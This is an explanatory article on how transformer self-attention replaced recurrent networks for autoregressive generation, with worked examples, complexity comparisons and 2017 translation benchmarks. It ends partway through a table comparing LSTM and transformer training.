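# Self-attention in place of recurrence for autoregressive generation: how it works and what it costs in data and compute

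## What a recurrent network does when it generates a sequence

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, with each element depending on all the earlier ones. The language models behind chatbots work this way, as do some systems that generate images and sound. Until the late 2010s, these models were usually recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of the earlier elements and update it at every step. Most large models now use self-attention instead, a layer in which each position draws directly on all earlier positions. This change made training much faster on modern chips but introduced new memory and compute demands.

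### Tokens, probabilities and the training loss

Such a model reads and predicts tokens. In text, a token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, puts a typical vocabulary at tens of thousands of tokens, which is enough to spell any rare word or typing error. In an image, a token may be a small patch. The examples below treat each word as one token.

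Take the sentence "The keys were still missing". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences of this length, far too many to list with a probability beside each. The chain rule of probability splits the problem into steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probability of the whole sentence is the probability of "The", times that of "keys" after "The", times that of "were" after "The keys", and so on to the end. This factorisation is exact, so the model only has to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far.

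The oldest method of predicting the next word is the n-gram model, which uses only the last few words and counts how often each continuation followed them in a large body of text. Hanada gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A model that predicts from two words uses only "city in", and may well continue with "India". Longer windows are difficult because most long sentences have never appeared before, so the practical limit is a window of four or five words in all. A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how many earlier words it can use.

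Training needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The standard one is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "missing" a probability of 0.9 where it is the next token, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.2, it adds about 1.6. The sum over all tokens equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss means making the real text more probable. The right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. A training program computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's weights, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

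Generation runs the same predictor in a loop. The network gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds it back in as the next input. Dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax changes how varied the text is. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give more variety. The same method can generate other kinds of data. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), the network's output at each step sets the distribution over the next input, though a good form for that distribution is hard to find when the data are long lists of real numbers.

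### The recurrent update

A recurrent network keeps its summary of the past in a fixed-size list of numbers, the recurrent state $h_t$. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) defines the general form in one line:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The new state is a function of the old state and the current token, and of nothing else. In the simplest version $f$ multiplies the old state by a matrix of weights $W$, multiplies the vector that represents the token by a second matrix $U$, adds the two results and a constant, and passes each number through a curve $\sigma$ that bends it:

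$$h_t=\sigma(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b)$$

The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can read a text of any length. The state starts at zero. A final matrix and a softmax convert each state $h_t$ into probabilities for the next token.

For the five-word sentence the steps run as follows. (A start marker, omitted here, supplies the probability of the first word.)

| Step | Token read | State needed first | Token predicted |
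|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | $h_0$ (all zeros) | keys |
| 2 | keys | $h_1$ | were |
| 3 | were | $h_2$ | still |
| 4 | still | $h_3$ | missing |
| 5 | missing | $h_4$ | end of sentence |

When the network generates, it has to go in order, since the fifth word does not exist until the network has predicted it. Any autoregressive model that generates token by token shares this constraint. During training, all five words are available from the start, but the recurrent network still cannot process every position at once, because step 5 depends on $h_4$, which depends on $h_3$, and so on back to the first word.

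Then the gradients have to come back. A change in $h_2$ affects the loss through the prediction at step 2, and also through $h_3$ and every state after it. Backpropagation through time, the usual method, therefore starts at the last step and works towards the first. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_t$, $J_t$ for the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, and $\ell_{t-1}$ for the direct contribution of the prediction at step $t-1$, each backward step computes

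$$g_{t-1}=J_t^{\top}g_t+\ell_{t-1}$$

So a program usually computes the gradients at steps 5, 4, 3 and 2, in that order, before the one at step 1, though it doesn't have to. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *ParaRNN* that the backward recurrence is linear in $g$, so a program can regroup its terms and finish in about $\log_2 n$ parallel rounds. The forward pass has no equally direct shortcut when $f$ is nonlinear, although some recurrences can train in parallel if they use extra computation or a restricted $f$.

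### Vanishing gradients and the gates of the LSTM

The backward chain has a second defect. To find how an early state influenced a late one, the program multiplies together one matrix $J_t$ for each step in between, and long products of similar matrices tend to shrink or blow up. Over fifty steps, a factor of 0.9 per step reduces the signal to half a per cent of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases it more than a hundredfold. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the account of both problems to 1994 work by Bengio and others. To control exploding gradients, they scale the gradient down whenever its overall size gets too large. Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with because the information about what to correct has faded. Hanada estimates that a simple recurrent network typically loses information about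 a word within about ten steps.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which dates from 1997, deals with this by giving the past an easier route through the network. Beside $h_t$ it keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state $m_t$, and changes it by addition:

$$m_t = F_t\odot m_{t-1}+I_t\odot\tilde m_t$$

The sign $\odot$ means component-by-component multiplication. $F_t$ and $I_t$ are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from $h_{t-1}$ and the current token. The forget gate $F_t$ sets how much of each old component is kept, and the input gate $I_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde m_t$ is added. A third gate, the output gate, controls which parts of the cell state appear in $h_t$. In the example sentence, one component might record that the subject, "keys", is plural. The network can hold the forget gate for that component near 1 until it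 reaches the verb, while overwriting other components.

The derivative along the direct path from $m_{t-1}$ to $m_t$ equals the forget gate. If the gate stays close to 1, the gradient passes back through many steps with little loss. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes a design that achieves this with recurrent connections whose weight is fixed at one. According to Hanada, a well-trained LSTM can hold information over several hundred steps. The steps must still be computed in order, however, because each gate at step $t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$.

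### Why more processors do not shorten the chain

How much the waiting slows the network depends on the hardware. The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the FLOPs in a neural network. Multiplying a matrix of $B$ rows and $D$ columns by one of $D$ rows and $F$ columns takes about $2BDF$ FLOPs, because each of the $BF$ numbers in the result is a sum of $D$ products. None of these sums depends on another, so a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many processing elements that work in parallel, can compute many of them at once. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that the GPU divides the result into tiles and assigns them to different groups of these elements.

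The chip also has to read its numbers from main memory, and the rate at which it can do this is called memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed has far outpaced bandwidth. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion FLOPs per second in a common 16-bit format, with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. The GPU can therefore do about 208 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, and an operation that needs fewer FLOPs per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

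A recurrent step on a single sequence does far less. Suppose the state has 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has about 16.8 million weights and takes up 33.6 megabytes. If the weights come from main memory, a Rubin takes about 1.7 microseconds to read them and about 8 nanoseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. For one matrix in one layer, 100,000 tokens therefore take around 0.17 seconds, nearly all of it spent rereading the same weights.

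The obvious remedy is to use each weight for many tokens each time it is loaded. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that the older H100 chip must process about 300 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. Those tokens can come from one sequence or several, but a recurrent network must process the tokens of one sequence one after another, so it needs about 300 separate sequences. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) observed in *Attention Is All You Need* that this remedy is most limited for long sequences, where it matters most, because they take up more memory and fewer of them fit on the chip together.

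Keeping the weights in the small, fast memory next to the processing elements also helps, as long as they fit. But spreading one large update across the chip adds delay. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, explain that the pieces of $h_t$ end up in different parts of the GPU from where the next step needs them, so the standard procedure writes them to main memory and reads them back before every token. Stacking more layers makes each update even slower. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, note that the delay of each update adds up over every token, in both the forward and backward passes. More processors can speed up the work inside a step or handle more sequences in parallel, but a sequence of $n$ tokens still takes $n$ steps, one after another.

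### A state that never grows

The other weakness is limited memory. A state of 4,096 numbers in 16-bit format occupies about 8 kilobytes, whether the network has processed five words or a novel. That state must hold everything the network will need later, but what it keeps is determined before the network processes the later text. Hanada gives the example of a long paragraph that opens with someone leaving home in London, describes a day in Manchester and ends with "I went back to". By then, a simple recurrent network may have lost everything from the first sentence.

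Poor training could be the cause in that example, and gates would help. Limited capacity is a separate problem, which would remain even if the gradients caused no trouble. Mishra and colleagues argue that state size, more than nonlinearity, explains why classical recurrent networks fall behind in language modelling. In their experiments, networks whose state was a single vector trailed two recurrent designs with much larger, matrix-shaped states by about 20 points on retrieval tasks. A longer vector would add capacity, but doubling its length quadruples the number of weights in $W$.

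### Attention added to a recurrent translator

The memory problem became apparent in machine translation. The neural translators of 2014 used two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder generated the translation from that vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) conjectured that the single vector was the bottleneck, and gave the decoder access to the source sentence as it generated the translation.

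Their encoder runs over the sentence in both directions and keeps a vector $h_j$ for every source word, which describes that word with its surroundings. Before the decoder writes word $i$, a small network $a$ compares the decoder's previous state $s_{i-1}$ with each $h_j$ and gives a score $e_{ij}=a(s_{i-1},h_j)$. A softmax over the source words turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. The decoder then receives a weighted average of the source vectors:

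$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

Each output word thus gets a new summary of the source. All the parts train together on pairs of sentences, without labels showing which words correspond. The system still learned to translate "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", with the weights skipping ahead to "Area" and then moving back through the other two words.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained both kinds of model on English and French sentences of up to 50 words. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, the plain model reached 17.82 and the model with attention 26.75. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, a model with attention beat the plain model, scoring 21.50. The results by sentence length fit the bottleneck explanation well, since the plain model got sharply worse as sentences grew, while the attention model trained on sentences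 of up to 50 words held steady even at 50 words and beyond. In one long example about doctors' admitting privileges, the plain model began correctly but later translated "his status as a health care worker" as "son état de santé", the state of his health. The established phrase-based system, Moses, still did better on the full test, scoring 33.30, and the best attention model passed it only on sentences without unknown words.

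Attention had largely solved the memory problem for the source sentence, but the computation was still sequential. The encoder read word by word in each direction, and the decoder computed $s_i$ from $s_{i-1}$, the previous output word and $c_i$. Attention also added a step to this sequence, because the scores for word $i$ depend on $s_{i-1}$ and could only be computed after it. The decoder still relied on its own fixed-size state to carry what it had written so far. Nearly all attention models of the next three years kept a recurrent network, until Vaswani and colleagues built a translator without one in 2017.

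## Computing one self-attention layer

Vaswani and colleagues replaced the recurrent state with self-attention, which compares each position in a sequence with others in the same sequence. All the vectors it needs are available when the layer starts. Their translation model had an encoder and a decoder, but most language models since then have kept only the decoder. The decoder's self-attention is causal, meaning that each position attends only to itself and the positions before it.

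### Queries, keys and values

The model first looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, its embedding, in a table of learned weights. Call the vector at position $i$ $x_i$. The first layer receives the embeddings, and each later layer receives the output of the layer below. The layer multiplies every $x_i$ by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=x_iW^Q,\qquad k_i=x_iW^K,\qquad v_i=x_iW^V$$

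*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the query, key and value as three roles of the same token. The query represents the token when the layer compares it with earlier tokens, and the key represents it when the layer compares a later token with it. The value is what the token contributes to the result. In "The keys were still missing", the query at "were" might match the keys of nouns that can serve as subjects, while the value for the word "keys" carries the information that the subject is plural. Because the matrices are separate, a token can match on one feature and pass on another. Training sets all three matrices, and nobody specifies which features they pick out.

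For position $i$, the layer then does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of $q_i$ with every key, which gives one score per position.
2. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key.
3. It replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity. This is the causal mask.
4. It applies a softmax to the scores, which gives the weights.
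5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

A program does this for all positions together by stacking the vectors as rows of matrices. Leaving out the mask, the whole calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a sequence of $n$ tokens, the rows of $Q$ are the $n$ queries and the rows of $K$ are the $n$ keys, all of length $d_k$. The rows of $V$ are the $n$ values, whose length $d_v$ can differ from $d_k$. The product $QK^{\top}$ is an $n\times n$ matrix whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the score of token $i$'s query against token $j$'s key. The mask sets every entry above the diagonal to minus infinity, and the softmax then normalizes each row separately. Multiplying the result by $V$ gives $n$ output rows, one per token.

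### A worked example

Suppose three tokens have keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so $d_k=2$. Each token's value equals its key, to keep the arithmetic short. The third token's query is $(2,0)$.

| Position | Key and value | Dot product with the query | Divided by $\sqrt2$ | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.446 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.108 |
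| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.446 |

The exponentials add up to 9.227, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output at position 3 is

$$0.446\,(1,0)+0.108\,(0,1)+0.446\,(1,1)\approx(0.89,\ 0.55)$$

The query's first component is large, so the two keys with a 1 in that position get most of the weight. The second token still contributes a little because softmax gives every finite score a positive weight.

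The mask has no effect at position 3, which has no later tokens, but it changes the output at position 2. Suppose the second query is $(0,2)$. Its dot products with the three keys are 0, 2 and 2, and without a mask the weights would be 0.108, 0.446 and 0.446, so nearly half of the weight would go to the third token, which comes later. The mask sets the third score to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The remaining exponentials, 1 and 4.113, give weights of 0.196 and 0.804, and the output is about $(0.20, 0.80)$ instead of $(0.55, 0.89)$. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is $(1,0)$ for any query.

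During training, position 2 has to predict the third token, and without the mask the model could copy it. The program has to apply the mask before the softmax, because setting the third weight to zero afterwards would leave the third token's score in the total that divides the other weights.

### Why the scores need scaling

Vaswani and colleagues justify dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ with an argument about variance. Suppose the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of one pair of components also has mean 0 and variance 1. A dot product sums $d_k$ such products, so its variance is $d_k$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{d_k}$. With 64 components, the standard deviation is 8, so scores of 8 or −8 are ordinary.

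Scores that large push the softmax weights toward 0 and 1. If two keys have dot products that differ by 8, their weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The slope of the weights with respect to either dot product is then about 0.0003, so almost no gradient gets through and the layer learns slowly. After division by 8, the scores differ by 1 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The slope with respect to the original dot product rises to about 0.025, more than seventy times as large.

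Vaswani and colleagues suspected this but did not show it. It would explain an earlier finding that a small scoring network, like the one in the 2014 translator, did better than unscaled dot products when $d_k$ was large. They preferred dot products because a chip can compute them as one large matrix multiplication. The variance assumption describes a new network better than a trained one, since training can make queries and keys longer, which makes the scores large again. Many current models therefore also use QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key before the dot product. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the AI researcher Raschka, lists it in 2026 models from Meta, Aleph Alpha and Thinking Machines Lab, among others.

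### Several heads

One softmax gives each position a single set of weights, and averaging the values with those weights loses information. An equal mix of the values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(0.5,0.5)$, which could also have come from one token with that value. If the computation at a position required the subject of the sentence for one purpose and the previous word for another, it would get a blend of the two.

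Multi-head attention runs several smaller attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Each has its own query, key and value matrices, so each has its own weights over the earlier positions. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a further matrix, $W^O$:

$$\text{MultiHead}(X)=[\text{head}_1,\dots,\text{head}_h]\,W^O$$

The 2017 base model used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Since eight times 64 is 512, the eight heads together take about as much computation as one full-width head. With eight heads or one, the layer's weights fill four 512 by 512 matrices, about 1.05 million weights in all.

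To test the design, Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the amount of computation constant. On English-to-German translation, one head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8, and 32 heads scored 25.4. The drop at 32 is likely due in part to narrower heads, since each query then has only 16 components. Keeping eight heads but cutting their queries and keys to 16 components also lowered the score, to 25.1. These differences are modest and come from one task and a model with 65 million weights, but the trained heads did specialise. In one sentence, several heads at the word "making" put weight on the distant words that complete "making … more difficult", and two others appeared to connect "its" with the noun it refers to.

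### Why order needs its own signal

A recurrent network takes in word order through the order of its updates, but the dot products in self-attention contain no information about order. If the first two tokens in the worked example swap places, their weights move with them and the output at position 3 is still $(0.89, 0.55)$. For the same reason, a single attention layer gives the same output at "and" in "The dog bit the man and" as in "The man bit the dog and". *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives the general result for attention without a mask: shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way.

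In a model with several layers, the causal mask provides some information about word order. In "dog bit man", "bit" can attend to "dog" but not "man", and in "man bit dog" the reverse is true, so the vector for "bit" differs between the two sentences when it enters the second layer. The mask also lets a head encode position. If the head weights all visible tokens equally, and some component of the value vector is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, the output in that component is $1/t$ at position $t$. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that models without explicit position information stayed competitive with standard ones, and that token positions could be recovered from their internal vectors. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves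 that such a model can in principle represent both absolute position and relative distance. However, the model has to learn this indirectly, and most designers supply position information explicitly.

Vaswani and colleagues did so by adding a second vector to each embedding, made of sines and cosines of the position:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)}=\sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)}=\cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

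Li compares each sine and cosine pair to the hand of a clock. With $d=8$ there are four hands, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fast hands distinguish neighbouring positions, and the slow ones distant positions. Moving $k$ tokens along turns each hand by a fixed angle, wherever the move starts, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would make it easy for the network to learn relative distances. In their tests, a table of learned position vectors scored almost the same (25.7 BLEU against 25.8). OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) used such a table, which has no entries for positions beyond its maximum length.

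### Rotary encodings

Relative distance often matters more than absolute position: an adjective usually belongs to a noun close by, wherever the pair appears in a document. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, built this into the scores with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It adds nothing to the embeddings. Instead, the layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by $\phi$, and $q$ and $k$ for one such pair from a query at position $m$ and a key at position $j$, as columns. Then

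$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(j\theta)\,k\big)=q^{\top}R\big((j-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

The two absolute angles cancel in the dot product, so position affects it only through the distance between the tokens. For the query $(2,0)$ and the key $(1,0)$, with $\theta=1$ radian, the dot product is 2 at distance zero, 1.08 at distance one and −0.83 at distance two. Positions 3 and 2 give the same dot product as positions 1,003 and 1,002. The values are not rotated, because position only needs to affect the weights.

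Each pair has its own speed, as in the sinusoids. In a head with 128 components and the usual base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, and the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. The slow pairs cause problems when a text is longer than those in training. Meta trained Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and by a calculation that Li cites, 36 of the 128 components in each head never complete a turn within that length. On longer texts, these components reach angles that did not occur in training. One remedy, Position Interpolation, divides all positions by a constant so that a long text fits the range used in training, but it also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, a later method, slows mainly the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones unchanged. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which makes most pairs turn more slowly from the start. Li warns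 that none of this guarantees good use of a long text, since a model can process tokens at a distant position without having learned to use the information there.

Su and colleagues also expected tokens to influence each other less as the distance between them grows. This is only a tendency, because each pair of dimensions contributes sines and cosines that rise and fall with distance. Jerad, Svete and colleagues found in controlled experiments (*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, 2026) that conventional RoPE acts more like a preference for nearby tokens within a limited range. It can hurt performance on tasks where the model must find distant information regardless of its position.

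RoPE remains the most common position encoding, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), but many new models use it in only some of their layers. Raschka's gallery includes models released in October and November 2026 by Meta, Aleph Alpha and the Marin project that use RoPE in layers limited to a window of recent tokens and no position encoding in layers that read the full context. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) proposes that this works because the local layers leave traces of relative position in the vectors, which the full-context layers can use. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) found that in models that mix attention with and without position encoding, the kind without it spreads its weights more broadly.

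Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no explicit position encoding in any layer. Most of its layers are recurrent, and these provide information about token order. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that omitted explicit position encoding from every layer.

### The full transformer block

Attention moves information between tokens. A second component, the feed-forward network, then processes each token's vector on its own:

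$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In the 2017 base model, the first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets negative numbers to zero, and the second matrix reduces the vector to 512 numbers again. Each layer has its own weights, which it uses at every position. The two matrices contain about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as the attention part has.

Neither component replaces the vector it receives. A residual connection adds the component's output to its input, so the token's vector passes up through the model and each component contributes a change. In the backward pass, the addition gives gradients a direct route through the layers, much as the LSTM's cell state does through time. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range: it shifts and rescales each token's vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned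 scale and offset. In the arrangement that Jurafsky and Martin describe as the most common, a block computes

$$O=X+\text{MultiHead}(\text{LayerNorm}(X))$$
$$H=O+\text{FFN}(\text{LayerNorm}(O))$$

Here $X$ holds the input vectors for all tokens and $H$ holds the output vectors. The original transformer normalised after each addition, but normalising first worked better. Since $H$ has the same shape as $X$, blocks can be stacked. The 2017 decoder had six blocks, and the largest GPT-3 model had 96. A final matrix and softmax turn the last block's output into next-token probabilities, as in a recurrent model.

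This design has changed little as models have grown. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds GPT-2 and the models of 2024 and 2025 structurally similar. The main differences are rotary positions, the SwiGLU activation function in the feed-forward network, and grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. Many of the largest models also divide the feed-forward network into separate "experts" and use only a few for each token; Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, that model also changes the residual path so that each layer can draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas a standard model adds all their outputs with equal weight.

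### Which calculations have to wait

To compute its output at position 5, an attention layer needs the vectors that the layer below produced at positions 1 to 5, but none of its own outputs at other positions. A chip can therefore work on all five words of "The keys were still missing" at once, whereas a recurrent layer must compute $h_4$ before it can start on $h_5$. The layers still run in order, since the second cannot start on a position until the first has finished that position and all earlier ones. A 96-layer model therefore has 96 blocks to run in sequence, regardless of how many tokens it reads.

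In a self-attention layer, information from the first word can also reach the last in a single step, while in a recurrent layer it has to persist through every update in between. But the self-attention layer has to compare every token with all earlier ones, which means about 500,000 pairs per head for a text of 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for one of 100,000. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that an attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent one when the sequence has fewer tokens than each vector has components, which was usually true of the sentences in machine translation.

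The same layer can also run one token at a time. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) writes out the parallel and sequential forms and shows that they are equivalent. In the sequential form, each step adds one key and one value to a growing memory and compares the new query with every key in it. Training uses the parallel form, and generation uses the sequential form.

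## Training on every position at once

An attention model can predict every token of a training text in one pass. The training program makes two copies of the text and shifts one by a position. One copy supplies the inputs, and the other supplies the targets, which are the tokens the model should predict:

| Position | Input | Tokens visible through the mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | (start) | The |
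| 2 | The | (start) The | keys |
| 3 | keys | (start) The keys | were |
| 4 | were | (start) The keys were | still |
| 5 | still | (start) The keys were still | missing |

The model processes all five inputs together and produces next-token probabilities at each position. The program computes a loss at each position and adds up the five losses, and one backward pass computes the gradient of the total.

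### Teacher forcing

During training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens and never its own predictions, a method called teacher forcing. The input at position 3 is "keys" even if the model assigned "keys" a very low probability at position 2. Without teacher forcing, the model would have to generate a token at position 2 before it could process position 3, and training would be as sequential as generation.

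Recurrent networks also normally train with teacher forcing, so they can process each position without waiting for the previous prediction. They still have to wait for the previous state to be computed, and attention removes that wait.

One pass is enough because of the causal mask. The output at position 3 does not depend on "were" or "still", so it is the same as if the text stopped after "keys". Without the mask, a program would have to run the model separately on the first token, the first two, the first three and so on. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, those runs would process about 8.4 million tokens, some 2,000 times as many as the single pass.

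Documents vary in length, so training programs often pack several into one sequence. A further mask can then stop tokens from attending to unrelated documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, describes such a mask, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had not used for its previous generation of models.

### Operations, sequential steps and path length

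Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with other layers on three measures: the total work, the number of operations that must run one after another, and the number of steps a signal takes between the two most distant positions. Short paths should make it easier to learn how distant words relate.

| Layer | Operations | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $O(n^2 d)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |
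| Recurrent | $O(n d^2)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(n)$ |
| Convolutional | $O(k n d^2)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(\log_k n)$ |
| Self-attention within a window | $O(r n d)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(n/r)$ |

$n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the number of components in each vector, $k$ the width of the convolution and $r$ the size of the window. $O$ means that the formula shows how the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors. For 1,000 tokens and vectors of 512 components, the formulas give about 512 million operations for attention and 262 million for recurrence. Attention does more work in this case, but it avoids the 1,000 sequential steps that the recurrent layer needs.

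The table leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and the output matrix $W^O$. Multiplying $n$ vectors by these four matrices takes about $4nd^2$ multiplications, which grows at the same rate as the table's entry for a recurrent layer. The scores and the weighted averages take another $2n^2d$. By the same count, an LSTM layer needs about $8nd^2$, because its three gates and its candidate each use two matrices. Attention therefore needs fewer multiplications than an LSTM up to about $n=2d$, but never fewer than the simplest recurrent layer, which needs $2nd^2$. The stronger argument for attention is that it needs fewer sequential steps, as the table shows.

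### Convolutional predecessors

Causal convolutions removed the sequential steps before attention did. A causal convolution computes the output at each position from that position and a few just before it, using the same weights at every position. Like attention, it can process all positions of a known text at once.

DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) generated raw audio this way. Its layers skip inputs, and the gaps double from layer to layer. Ten such layers, each with a filter width of two, cover 1,024 audio samples, whereas ten without gaps would cover 11. WaveNet trained in parallel but still had to generate audio one sample at a time.

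Two convolutional systems applied the idea to translation. ByteNet also used growing gaps, so the number of operations between two words grew with the logarithm of their distance. In ConvS2S, it grew in proportion to the distance. ConvS2S overtook Google's recurrent translator, GNMT. In the figures that Vaswani and colleagues collected, it scored 25.16 BLEU from English to German against GNMT's 24.6, with less than half the training compute. Convolution offered parallel training and good translations before the transformer did, but it needed many layers to connect distant words, and its weights depended on relative position rather than on what the words were. ConvS2S still used attention to connect its decoder to the source sentence.

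### The translation experiment of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and, separately, on 36 million English-French pairs. Each update used about 25,000 tokens in each language. The base model trained for 100,000 updates, which took 12 hours on a machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The big model, with 213 million weights, trained for 300,000 updates in 3.5 days.

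| System | Main layer | German BLEU | German FLOPs | French BLEU | French FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | convolutional | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| GNMT | recurrent | 24.6 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S | convolutional | 25.16 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ | 40.46 | $1.5\times10^{20}$ |
| Mixture of experts | recurrent | 26.03 | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | 40.56 | $1.2\times10^{20}$ |
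| GNMT ensemble | recurrent | 26.30 | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | 41.16 | $1.1\times10^{21}$ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | convolutional | 26.36 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ | 41.29 | $1.2\times10^{21}$ |
| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | attention | 28.4 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

On the German task, the big transformer scored 3.8 points higher than GNMT with the same estimated compute. It also beat the best ensemble, a group of models that translate together, by two points. Even the base model beat every rival, using about a seventh of GNMT's estimated compute.

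The French result is less one-sided. The base model scored below every competing model in the French column, though it used a small fraction of their compute. The big model's score is 41.8 in the paper's table but 41.0 in its discussion of the results. Either score is higher than those of the other single models, but 41.0 is slightly below both ensembles.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations, rather than counting them, by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed of 9.5 trillion FLOPs per second for a P100. Eight of these over 3.5 days give $2.3\times10^{19}$. The column therefore measures chip time more than the arithmetic performed. The experiment also compares complete systems that different teams built and trained in different ways, so it does not isolate the effect of replacing recurrence.

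### Training a recurrent network on many sequences

A recurrent network can also fill a GPU by processing many sequences in parallel. Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter tested the limits of this approach with *FlashRNN* (2024), a set of GPU programs for recurrent networks. The fastest programs of their own design keep the recurrent weights in registers, the fastest memory on the chip. The programs can also divide the state into independent heads, each with a smaller weight matrix.

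One experiment compared a transformer with 162 million weights to a version whose attention layers were replaced with LSTM layers. Each version was trained on 15 billion tokens with eight H100 GPUs. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures the quality of the predictions, and lower is better.

| Sequence layer | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
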